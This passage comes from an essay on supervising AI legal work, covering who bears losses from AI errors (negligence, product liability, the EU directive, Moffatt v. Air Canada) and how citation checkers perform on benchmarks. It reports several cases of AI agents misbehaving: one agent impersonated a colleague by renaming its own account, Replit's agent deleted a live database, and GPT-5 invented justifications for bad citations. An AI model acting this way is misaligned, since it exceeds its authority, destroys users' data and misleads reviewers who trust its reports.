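They then simulated a project in which control could pass back and forth between a human and an AI system. A learned policy for switching did better than leaving either in charge throughout. When the project started under AI control, the human was in charge 46% of the time at the baseline strength of incident clustering, 1% when clustering was half as strong, and 74% when it was one and a half times as strong. The human's share fell steeply as human time became more expensive. Higher handover costs made whoever started in charge more likely to stay there. The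 percentages depend on the simulation's assumptions, including how much checking reduces later errors, and shouldn't be taken as targets for a real team.

The model also assumes that the supervisor learns of each incident promptly, which may be its least realistic assumption. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to trace where the error began in 95 failed runs. The typical error entered 18% of the way through a run, long before the visible failure. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it.

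In one recorded run, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. No error message appeared, but a supervisor who read the first message would have noticed the problem at once.

Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so their results do not show how often an early check of a successful run would be wasted. But early checks are usually short. Before a legal research agent starts drafting, a partner can spend five minutes confirming that it has the right court, the right version of the statute and a sensible list of questions. If one of these is wrong, looking up all forty citations afterwards may not reveal the mistake, because every case could be real but from the wrong state.

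## Who should bear the loss

A supervisor who makes every worthwhile check will still miss some errors, and someone has to pay for the resulting losses. Court sanctions do little for the person harmed. A $3,000 fine punishes a lawyer for an invented citation, but it doesn't repay a client whose claim failed because the brief left out a controlling case. To recover the loss, the client has to rely on negligence, product liability or contract law, or on someone's insurance. Who pays also affects how carefully people check, because most people take more care to avoid losses they would bear themselves.

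### Five grounds for recovering a loss

Suppose an AI system misses the controlling case, nobody at the firm notices, and the client loses $50,000. Five grounds could justify making someone other than the client bear the loss.

| Ground | Who pays | When |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent supervision | The supervisor or the firm | They took too little care in choosing, instructing or checking the delegate |
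| Employer's liability for employees | The employer, however careful | An employee was at fault while doing the job |
| Product liability | The maker, and sometimes the importer or seller | A defective product caused a type of harm that the law covers |
| Contract | Whichever party accepted the risk | The terms are valid and apply to this loss |
| Insurance | The insurer, up to a limit | The policy covers the claim and no exclusion applies |

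The clearest change when AI does the work is in employer's liability. If a careless associate misses the case, the firm pays even if the partner reviewed the brief properly. If an AI system misses it and everyone used the system with reasonable care, there is no careless employee, and the client may have no claim. Ayres and Balkin (2024) object to this kind of result in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, arguing that people generally should not get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. Since an AI system has no intentions to examine, they would judge its conduct by an objective standard, such as reasonableness, and hold the people and companies behind it responsible.

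Contracts mostly favor the vendor. Software terms commonly disclaim accuracy and limit what the vendor owes to the fees paid over some period. Webb, the supervisor in *Hill*, had read a disclaimer like this and believed the sales representative instead. If the limit is one year's fees, a firm that pays $6,000 a year would recover at most $6,000 of the $50,000. The client never signed the vendor's terms, so it can still sue the firm, and the firm bears the rest of the loss.

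Companies that deal with other people's AI agents are also using terms to protect themselves. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give their login details to an AI agent would bear any resulting losses.

Insurance can spread a loss without settling who was at fault, but some insurers are limiting coverage for AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion, for professional liability and other policies, that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. Wording that broad in a law firm's policy could leave a partner uninsured because an associate used a chatbot without mentioning it.

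Insurers have good reason to be nervous, because AI errors can cause claims at many firms at once. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 a year and will almost never see more than 130. If all the firms use one AI model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a bad update causes a claim at every firm, the average is still 100 a year, but most years have no claims and a bad year has 10,000. Real portfolios lie somewhere between these two cases, but nobody knows where.

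### Employee, contractor or tool

An AI system works under someone's direction, much as an employee does, but an employee is a legal person with duties, whom a client can sue and an employer can dismiss. An employer's liability also normally depends on the employee's fault, and it isn't obvious what fault means for software.

Independent contractors choose their own methods, as AI agents increasingly do. Someone who hires a competent contractor usually isn't liable for the contractor's carelessness, because the injured person can sue the contractor directly. An AI system has no money, no insurance and no legal standing, so the same rule would leave the injured person with nobody to sue.

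The law currently treats AI systems as tools, which is probably the closest fit. *Machines Without Principals*, an article on liability for autonomous machines, describes existing machines as agents or instruments of people and companies that courts can hold accountable, but adds that fully autonomous machines may be quite different. AI agents already differ from a tool like a hammer, because they take steps that nobody specified and their vendors can replace the model overnight. The more the system decides, the harder it is to justify making the user bear the loss on the grounds that the user was in control.

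Some scholars have proposed making AI systems legal persons. Shruti Rajagopalan argues against this in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have had legal personality, but always through human officeholders whom the law could find, question and replace. AI agents, by contrast, act without legal status and sometimes without any identifiable person responsible for them. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) also think personhood is unnecessary. They would attribute an AI system's conduct to a person or company for particular legal purposes, which they think would achieve the same aims as personhood.

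A Canadian tribunal took much the same approach in a small but widely cited case. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that travelers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after flying. The answer linked to a page on the same website with the airline's real policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt flew and applied within the 90 days, but got no refund.

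In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers of the Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website". He saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. The airline mentioned contract terms in its defense but never produced them. Moffatt won $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

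The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which requires a lack of reasonable care. The decision cites no evidence about how Air Canada built, tested or monitored the chatbot, because the airline supplied none. Rivers inferred a lack of care mainly from the wrong answer and the airline's failure to explain it. If other courts reason this way, companies that deploy chatbots will face something close to liability without fault, at least when they offer no evidence of their testing. But a small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and an airline that prepared its case more thoroughly might have done better.

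Moffatt's position also differs from a lawyer's because a customer may rely on what a company's chatbot tells them, but a lawyer has a professional duty to check. A law firm's client is in Moffatt's position, since they see a finished brief and have no reason to look up its citations.

### What counts as reasonable care

American courts often explain negligence with a formula from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion about a runaway barge. A precaution is due if:

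*B* < *P* × *L*

*B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the loss it would prevent, and *L* is the size of that loss. The formula is the rule for deciding when to check, expressed in dollars and counting everyone's losses.

Suppose a check costs $1,000 and would prevent a 40% chance of a $5,000 loss. The expected loss is $2,000, which is more than the check costs, so a firm that skips the check is negligent and must pay if the loss occurs. Now suppose the firm could spend $10,000 to redo the AI system's research, which would prevent a 5% chance of a $50,000 loss. The expected loss is only $2,500, so the firm is not negligent if it doesn't redo the research, and the client bears all $50,000 if the loss occurs.

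This matters for AI because the first example resembles an error of commission and the second an error of omission. Looking up a citation takes a minute, so a firm that lets an invented case through has nearly always skipped a precaution it should have taken. But finding a missing case may mean repeating the research. Negligence law therefore tends to leave clients with the losses from omissions, which are also the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch and clients are least likely to discover.

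Under *strict liability*, the firm pays for the loss however careful it was. The firm still would not redo the research in the second example, because redoing it would cost $10,000 and the expected loss is only $2,500. The same errors would occur, but the firm would pay for them instead of the client.

But strict liability can change whether the firm uses AI at all. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, made the general argument in 1980. Courts judge how carefully someone did something, but rarely whether they did it too often. Under negligence, a person who takes due care doesn't pay for the harm they still cause, so they may do too much of a risky activity.

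Suppose the research would cost $10,000 by hand and $8,000 with AI, including a sensible review. Assume for simplicity that the hand research carries no risk. Using AI saves the firm $2,000 but exposes the client to an expected loss of $2,500, so together they are $500 worse off. A court that asks whether the firm should have redone the work will find no negligence. Under strict liability, the firm would have to count the $2,500 and would do the work by hand. A court could reach the same result by requiring the firm to take care in deciding whether to use AI. Ayres and Balkin suggest this when they include the choice to use AI among the risks to regulate.

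Shavell's argument is strongest when the injured person is a stranger, because a client can negotiate. A client who knew about the $2,500 risk could insist on research by hand or accept the risk in exchange for a lower fee. But most clients don't know the risk, and their lawyers often don't either, because almost no reliable error rates exist.

### The user, the vendor or the firm

One reason to make the user bear the loss is that the user knows what the AI's work is for. A lawyer knows that a summary is for a ten-million-dollar lawsuit rather than a student's notes and can check it accordingly, while the vendor cannot tell. The user also chose the tool and is usually the last person able to stop an error. Ayres and Balkin, writing about defamation, think users must take reasonable steps to verify what an AI system produces before they publish it, though they allow that some future models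 may be reliable enough to trust. On the Thai benchmark, the strongest models were already close to that reliability when it came to not inventing statutes, but a citation can be wrong in other ways.

Vendors know more than users do about how often their systems fail, and only vendors can change the model. A single improvement also helps every user. If a $1 million fix would save each of 200,000 users an average of $20 in losses, it is worth $4 million in total, but no user would pay for it alone. On this argument, vendors who don't pay for errors will invest too little in preventing them. Liability would also give vendors a reason to measure their error rates, although a vendor might measure less if the results could be used as evidence against it.

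If vendors had to pay for every loss, lawyers would have less reason to check the AI's work, and vendors would have to charge students more to cover litigators' losses. Ayres and Balkin propose a narrower duty for designers, modeled on the law of defective design, under which a court weighs a product's risks against its usefulness. Designers would have to test the system, reduce foreseeable risks and keep updating it, and a warning would not excuse careless design.

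The loss could also fall on the deployer, the organization that uses an AI system to serve other people, which in practice is the law firm or the airline. Shavell's argument favors holding the deployer liable without proof of fault. So does the comparison with employees, since a firm already pays for its associates' negligence however well it supervised them. Ayres and Balkin are sometimes closer to this position than to ordinary negligence, because they compare the user of AI to an employer, but they would apply strict liability to AI only where the law already applies it to people.

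If firms had to pay for every AI error but only for careless human ones, a firm might prefer an associate with an 8% chance of a blameless mistake to an AI system with a 5% chance. Clients would then suffer more errors, because the rule penalizes using AI rather than causing harm. A fairer rule would make the firm pay for a given kind of error whether a person or an AI system made it.

Who should pay depends on the type of error. The lawyer who signs is the obvious choice for an invented citation, because a lookup would have caught it. For a missed case, the firm is better placed than the client to bear the loss, since it chose the method and can spread the loss over its fees, but the vendor may be the only one able to make such misses rarer. One reasonable arrangement would have the firm compensate the client for both errors, then recover from the vendor if the tool performed worse than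 claimed. Current contracts usually prevent that recovery. The arrangement would also raise fees, and a small firm without insurance might not be able to pay a large claim.

### Blaming the nearest person

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, gives a reason to be wary of making whoever is closest to the error bear the loss. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the system and the people who designed and managed it.

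During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor. Headlines blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the operators wrongly inferred it from an auxiliary tank that stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and kept the plant running. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but other people had more control over the conditions that produced them.

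How well "crumple zone" describes lawyers depends on the error. It fits most of the sanctions cases poorly, because a lawyer who files an invented case could have looked it up in a minute and so had far more control than the operators did. It better describes an associate whose firm requires an AI tool, allows two hours for a review that needs ten, and then blames the associate for a case the tool missed. Local counsel who receive a brief an hour before the deadline are somewhere in between, because they can refuse to sign, but the client may lose the case if they do.

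A rule that makes the firm bear the loss instead of the individual partly addresses Elish's concern, because the firm sets the deadlines and buys the tools. Rule 11 already does this to some extent, since a court must ordinarily hold the law firm jointly responsible for a sanction.

### Whether the errors are foreseeable

People are generally liable in negligence only for harm they could have foreseen, and several sanctioned lawyers told judges that they did not know AI could invent cases. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, March 2026) argues that fabrication is a "foreseeable engineering risk" that follows from how language models work.

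They base this on a small mathematical model of attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier words when choosing the next one. Their model has one attention unit and four types of content: neutral facts, correct law, an unsettled legal question, and falsehood. Each type is an arrow in space. At every step, the model takes a weighted average of the arrows so far and produces the type whose arrow best matches it. Given a prompt based on *Mata*, the model produces two pieces of fact and six of correct law, then switches to falsehood.

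Restrepo and colleagues conclude that spot-checking the start of a brief is dangerous, because good early paragraphs may give a reviewer false confidence just before the fabrications begin. They also conclude that the risk is highest on unsettled questions, where the lawyer most needs help.

Both are plausible, but the model is weak evidence for them. The researchers call it an intentional simplification, and they chose the arrows by hand. Falsehood is at (0.9, 0.5) and correct law at (0.8, 0). If the 0.9 were 0.7 and nothing else changed, the model would never switch to falsehood. The paper does not test whether fabrications in real briefs tend to come late or after an unsettled question, although someone could check this in the filings courts have already identified.

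The legal conclusion doesn't depend on the model. After *Mata*, Opinion 512 and hundreds of reported cases, a lawyer can foresee fabrication without knowing anything about attention. Restrepo and colleagues acknowledge that courts can already sanction it under existing duties. Foreseeability is also only part of a negligence claim. A client suing for malpractice must show that the lawyer fell below the standard of care and that this caused a loss. In the $10,000 redo example, the firm could foresee the 5% risk and was still not negligent.

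If the errors are foreseeable, vendors can foresee them too, but American courts have no settled rule on whether a vendor is liable for bad AI legal research. Restrepo and colleagues point to *Nazario v. ByteDance* (2025), in which a New York trial court let product liability and negligence claims about an algorithm's design go forward without deciding whether the defendants were liable. Product liability in most American states also excludes purely financial losses, which are usually the only kind a failed lawsuit causes.

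### The new European product rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product subject to liability without fault, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. The directive will apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. A company that sells another developer's AI agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer, as ActuIA points out.

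The directive addresses several common complaints about suing over AI. A person whose case is too technically complex to prove in the ordinary way need only show that a defect was likely, without explaining how the AI system works. A maker cannot limit its liability to the victim by contract, and a warning does not make a defective product safe. If a product can develop unexpected behavior, its maker remains liable for the harm that behavior causes. Makers can still escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, but that would be hard to prove for a problem as well known as invented citations.

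The directive does not help the client who lost $50,000, because purely financial loss does not trigger liability under it. It covers death and injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, as well as damage to property and loss of data. Only individuals can claim, and the directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used even partly for them. A patient injured because an AI system left an allergy out of a medical summary might therefore have a claim, but a company whose live database an AI agent deleted, as happened with Replit's agent in 2025, would not.

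Even that claim could be hard to make, because the directive does not count information, such as the contents of media files and e-books, as a product. Courts will probably have to decide whether a wrong sentence from an AI system is information or evidence that the software is defective.

The directive does not affect other claims under national law, so a client can still sue a lawyer for negligence or breach of contract. It also needs national legislation to take effect, because a directive does not ordinarily bind private companies by itself. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on December 4 that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

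A second proposal might have helped more with financial losses. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued about reviving it, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Socialists and Greens want AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do, and one Green member compared faulty AI to an exploding phone charger. Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force. But the AI Act mainly regulates how companies build and sell AI systems, and complying with it doesn't compensate anyone.

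### How jurors assign blame

When a case reaches an American jury, the outcome also depends on what ordinary people think a careful professional should have done. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this with two invented malpractice cases against radiologists. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment, in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain.

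When AI wasn't mentioned, 56% of participants sided with the patient against the radiologist. When an AI system had also missed the bleeding, half did. When the system had found the bleeding and the radiologist had disagreed, nearly three-quarters did. Telling participants the system's error rate helped the radiologist. When both had missed the bleeding and participants learned how often the system's negative results were wrong, a third sided with the patient.

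In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the researchers then varied when the radiologist read the scan. In both versions, the AI system correctly flagged the scan, the radiologist wrongly overruled it, and the patient suffered the same injury. Among participants told that the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI result, 74.7% (106 of 142) found a breach of duty. Among those told that the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result, 52.9% (74 of 140) did.

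These results suggest that liability can reward the wrong kind of review. A professional who wrongly overrules an AI system gets more blame than one who never had it, while one who accepts its mistake gets slightly less. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have a strong incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients then pay for unnecessary follow-up tests. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an earlier experiment with 2,000 American adults that supports this. Its researchers concluded that doctors who follow AI advice to use a nonstandard treatment are probably safer from lawsuits than many people think.

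In the second study, forming a judgment before seeing the AI result reduced blame, which offers a partial remedy. A lawyer could list the expected cases before opening an AI draft and keep the list as evidence of that earlier judgment.

These findings all come from people who read short descriptions of invented cases. AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, notes that the results may not predict real verdicts, and that nobody knows whether a double reading would help when the AI system misses the abnormality too. Lawyers should be especially careful about relying on the finding that agreement with AI reduces blame, because the lawyers in the sanctions cases had all, in effect, agreed with the AI system, and judges did not count that in their favor.

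Radiologists don't agree on who should pay. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a bad outcome from AI, and another 41% favored sharing it with the manufacturer.

### Whether sanctions deter

Sanctions are meant to make lawyers check, and Cao (2026) argues in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* that they do. In Cao's model, as in the Hand formula, checking is worthwhile only when the stakes justify the burden. Cao finds that checking is breaking down in scientific publishing, where reviewers face little penalty for missing a false reference. In law, Cao states, lawyers now check AI-drafted briefs because penalties make skipping the check worse for them than doing it.

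The incentive is real, but fines alone are too small to create it. Forty lookups at one minute each cost about $200 for a lawyer who bills $300 an hour. If skipping them carries a 1% chance of a sanction, the median fine of $3,000 amounts to an expected cost of $30. The total penalty would have to exceed $20,000 before the lookups paid for themselves. Suspension, removal from a case, a lost client or an embarrassing news story could easily cost that much, so lawyers who think about those consequences have good reason to check. (The hourly rate and the 1% are invented, and a lawyer who thinks the risk is 0.1% would need to fear a $200,000 penalty.)

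Cao does not measure how many lawyers check, and the case counts seem to be evidence that sanctions do not deter well. At the pace Vaquill recorded up to October, American entries involving lawyers will rise from 207 in 2025 to about 465 in 2026, whereas one might expect effective sanctions to reduce the number.

But sanctions may still be deterring lawyers even though the count is rising, because the total number of AI-assisted filings is unknown. The share that led to a reported case fell if lawyers filed three times as many in 2026 as in 2025, but rose if they filed only one and a half times as many. Rulings also come months after the filings they concern. The figures do rule out the strongest claim for sanctions, that three years of publicity would end the problem.

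The threat did not stop Wilson from filing new fabrications after apologizing in court, and it can't easily deter lawyers who don't know that AI was involved, such as the local counsel in *Withers*. For such lawyers, a rule against signing anyone's work without checking it would be more useful than a larger fine for misusing AI.

A better test would be to draw a random sample of filings from each year, look up every citation, and see whether the share of briefs with an invented case is falling. Courts have the filings, and the lookups are quick. The same audit could record how often real cases fail to support the point they are cited for. That would take longer, but it would show whether lawyers are checking more carefully or only checking for the errors judges punish. A lawyer can now avoid nearly all risk of sanctions by confirming that every case exists, even if the brief misses the decision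 that would have won.

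## Tools that check the work

Software can do most of the work of confirming that the cases cited in a brief exist. A *verification tool* checks finished work against sources or formal rules, and a citation checker does this for legal papers. A checker might establish, from easiest to hardest, that the sources exist, that the quotations match them, that the sources support the claims, and that nothing important is missing.

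Hicks (2026) wrote *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* for the Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener. It matches common mistakes to remedies. For example, the only remedy it lists for a concession that hurts the client is "a lawyer who knows the client and the case".

### The steps of a citation check

Liu and colleagues use the citation *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993) as an example. It gives the parties' names, the volume and series of law reports, the decision's first page (762), the page the brief relies on (767), the court and the year.

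The software first has to find the citation in the text and separate these parts. This is mostly pattern matching, but the software also has to work out which case a lawyer's short form refers to. For example, "*Id.* at 815" means page 815 of the case just cited.

Next the tool looks up the citation, 997 F.2d 762. If it finds no match, the case may be invented, the citation may be mistyped, or the database may not include the case. CourtListener's lookup covers more than 18 million citations, but it found no match for 2,854 of the 27,949 different citations that Liu and colleagues extracted from appeal briefs of 2012 to 2021. Most of the unmatched citations had Westlaw or Lexis numbers. Nearly all of those cases must be real, since the briefs predate ChatGPT.

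If a case does come up, the software compares its name with the name in the brief and accepts the match if they are similar enough. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025) describes a journalist's trial of one checker. The checker marked a real case as invalid because his brief had "U.S. Dep't of Justice" where the database had the name in full, and it scored the two names as 71.7% similar. A looser threshold would avoid this false alarm but might let through a different case against the same department.

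The software then finds page 767 and compares any quotation with the text. Computers are good at exact matching, but lawyers may alter quotations with brackets and ellipses, and some differences are too small to call errors. Liu and colleagues could not decide whether writing "fact checking" for "factchecking" was an error, so they accepted a flag on it but did not require one.

Reading the decision takes the most judgment. A sentence can bind later courts if it is part of the reasoning that decided the case, but not if it is a side remark. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, list this distinction among the hard problems for AI, along with the rank of the court and which version of the law was in force at the time of the events. People also disagree about such questions. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, had three legal analysts judge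 whether citations supported the claims attached to them. All three gave the same answer for nine of ten citations from court opinions and eight of ten from briefs.

A case that supports the claim may no longer be legally valid. Lawyers check this with a *citator*, a service that records how later courts have treated each decision. This check is hard to automate well because a later court may reject only part of a decision. According to Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard’s and KeyCite* (2026), the legal software company Filevine has built a citator that examines the passage a lawyer selects, while other tools apply their warnings to whole opinions. The Free Law Project is building a free citator, but for now lawyers have to pay for one.

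These steps check only what is in the draft. To find an omission, the software would have to do the research itself. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight search models on 170 real questions from public defenders in New Jersey. On average, the best model's top five results contained only 37% of the relevant passages. A tool like this could still suggest a useful authority that the draft lacks, but if it found none, that would be weak evidence that the draft is complete.

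### How many errors the checkers catch

Liu and colleagues' detection benchmark, published in June 2026, consists of 1,300 short excerpts, 1,000 of them from the older appeal briefs. The researchers planted errors in half of those 1,000, using the five types they had found in real filings, such as quotations with a word or two replaced. The other 300 excerpts are language models' statements of what real cases decided. The researchers checked these by hand and found only 42 correct.

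AI systems checked 390 of the excerpts for errors and could search CourtListener and the web. The table shows the share of errors caught by GPT-5 and by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8.

| Error | GPT-5 with search | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 100% | 93.5% |
| Wrong case name | 100% | 83.8% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misstated content | 83.2% | 66.4% |
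| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| All errors | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| *Share of flags that were correct* | 40.8% | 76.1% |

GPT-5 caught more, but about six of every ten flags it raised were wrong. It caught far fewer errors without searching, only 58.2%. The figures for single error types are rough (GPT-5's result for wrong pages could be off by 16 points either way). The invented cases were also easier to catch than many that have turned up in practice, because each cited a series of law reports that doesn't exist. ChatGPT's inventions in *Mata* cited real series.

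### Closed databases and missing pages

Some of the failures occur because a free checker can't look up every citation. The 390 excerpts included 132 sound citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as errors, GPT-5 25% and Claude Code 11%. The stronger systems looked elsewhere before deciding. For example, GPT-5 found nothing under the Westlaw number of *Walters v. Benedict College*, a 2006 case, but accepted the citation after finding a federal court document online that cited the case. That inference is sensible for a case that old, but it would be riskier for a recent one, because court filings, and even a few rulings, now contain AI errors.

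Page numbers can be hard to check because the official numbering comes from commercial publishers' editions, and free copies of decisions often lack it. About a fifth of the opinions the AI systems retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. In one run, GPT-5 found both quotations in the text of a Supreme Court decision but couldn't tell which pages they were on, so it left the page reference unconfirmed and didn't flag it.

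GPT-5 also ran out of steps. It had 30 per excerpt, and reaching that limit explained over a third of the misses the researchers examined. It often wasted steps repeating searches that had already failed. It averaged 15.3 steps on excerpts with about 3.5 citations each, so a brief with forty citations would take roughly 175 steps at that rate.

But missing page numbers can't fully explain the poor results on wrong pages. Verma gave the models the text of the cited page and asked whether it supported the claim. The 14 configurations tested included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Verma swapped in an unrelated case, the models detected 93% to 100% of the errors. When Verma changed only the page number, so that the models received a different page of the right case, they detected 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

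One opinion quoted a decision about a Trump casino for the point that statements "must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which discusses competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and attributed to that page a sentence that does not appear there. About two-thirds of the missed errors that Verma examined came with an invented justification like this one. A supervisor who reads the checker's reasons could therefore be more confident in a bad citation than one who sees only a verdict.

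In 92% of the errors involving quotations that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words did not appear on the cited page. An ordinary text search would have caught these errors, so a checker should use one for quotations and reserve the language model for questions of meaning.

Verma also tried telling the models to check the specific page. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning then caught 73% of wrong pages in court opinions, up from 60%, but it also wrongly flagged 20% of sound citations, up from 13%. The instruction mostly made the model more likely to flag any citation, whether or not it was wrong.

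A wrong page number is often harmless, but Verma used it as a stand-in for the more serious error of citing a case that is on topic but doesn't support the claim. The stand-in is imperfect because a neighboring page may also support the claim. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

### Tests of commercial products

There is much less independent evidence on the checkers that law firms buy. The journalist who tried CiteCheck AI reported that it caught the fake citations. It also raised false alarms over case names, which the journalist didn't mind. Above the Law's *New Tool Catches AI Hallucinations in Legal Briefs* (2026) praised another product, RealityCheck, after a trial on one brief already known to be bad. Neither trial was large enough to give an error rate.

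Vendors and developers publish larger numbers that are hard to interpret. Filevine's *Solving Hallucinations with LOIS* reports a test on 68 filings that courts had already sanctioned or criticized. The company's tool verified 61.8% of their 2,073 citations, leaving almost 800 unverified. Without knowing how many of those were wrong, a buyer can't calculate the detection rate or the rate of false flags. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) announces a free checker that takes about eight minutes per document. Its developers tried it on 26 filings with false citations, but the announcement gives no accuracy figures.

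Access to a full commercial database doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Hallucination-Free?* tested research tools rather than checkers, and the best performer, Lexis+ AI, answered only 65% of questions accurately. That result is from 2024, and the products have changed since. A law firm that wants current figures could use a free trial to run Liu and colleagues' excerpts through a product and count the false flags on some of its own old briefs.

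### When nearly all the citations are sound

The share of flags that are correct depends on both the checker and how common errors are. Suppose a checker catches 85% of bad citations and flags 5% of sound ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 citations.

| Share of citations that are bad | Bad citations flagged | Sound citations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
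| 25% | 2,125 | 375 | 85% |
| 5% | 425 | 475 | 47% |
| 1% | 85 | 495 | 15% |

About a quarter of the citations in Liu and colleagues' benchmark contain errors. Errors are usually rarer in practice, so a larger share of an equally accurate checker's flags will be wrong. If the tested excerpts had the same mix as the full set, GPT-5 raised about 40 wrong flags per 100 sound citations and Claude Code about six. At those rates, if one citation in a hundred were bad, only about 2% of GPT-5's flags and 9% of Claude Code's would be correct.

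A plain database lookup has the same problem. CourtListener lacked about 10% of the citations in the older briefs. If 1% of a brief's citations are invented and the lookup flags everything it can't find, only about one flag in eleven will point to an invented case.

A checker whose flags are mostly wrong can still be worth using. At the 1% rate, a forty-citation brief would get about two false flags, which take a few minutes to clear, and one brief in three would get a correct flag. But a reviewer who has dismissed fifty false flags in a row may dismiss the next one without looking.

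A second check on the flagged citations reduces false alarms. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, about 75% of the citations flagged by both will be bad, but only 72% of all the bad citations will be caught. AI checkers tend to make the same mistakes, so a different database or a person would make a better second check than another language model.

### Proofs that software can check completely

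In mathematics, a checker can be good enough that the author's error rate hardly matters. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write formal theorems and proofs. A small core program checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps, and rejects the proof if one doesn't. Unless the core program has a bug, Lean rejects every bad proof, even if an AI system produces 99 of them for each good one.

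Lean also catches omissions inside a proof, because it rejects any step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. In a legal argument, nothing on the page shows that a step is missing.

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-produced disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and Lean accepted the proof, as the researcher Sophie Huiberts reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). The conjecture concerns polyhedra, shapes with flat sides, in any number of dimensions. It was that a single polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions limits how many edges one must walk along to get from any corner to any other. Disproving it requires showing that for every polynomial, some polyhedron has two corners farther apart than the polynomial allows.

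A mathematician who wants to rely on the result needs to read the formal statement, but doesn't need to know how often the AI system makes mistakes. If someone had written the statement the wrong way round, so that for every polyhedron there is some polynomial that its longest walk exceeds, it would be trivially true, because the polynomial can be zero. Lean would accept a correct proof of it, but the conjecture would remain open. The definitions of "polyhedron", "edge" and "distance" need the same care. Reading them takes expertise, but they are usually much shorter than the proof.

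Few legal questions can go through a checker like this. A program can calculate a deadline that falls 21 days after a document was served, but a person may still have to decide whether service was valid and whether an exception applies. Linna and Linna point to terms such as "reasonableness", which legislators leave open for judges to interpret. In many lawsuits, the parties disagree about what the formal statement should be.

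### Where to put the check

Checks can run earliest inside the drafting tool, where the writer can fix an error before anyone relies on it. The Free Law Project offers a connector that lets several popular AI assistants search CourtListener while they work. Vendors have a commercial reason to build in checks. Black's *Fighting Hallucinations* cites an industry survey in which 84% of legal professionals said that reduced trust in the results had affected their firm's adoption of AI.

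Users can also become careless when they believe a tool checks its own work, which is a particular problem if it doesn't. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for State Farm who thought her AI platform was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations itself. It did not check them, and nonexistent authorities appeared across eight court filings.

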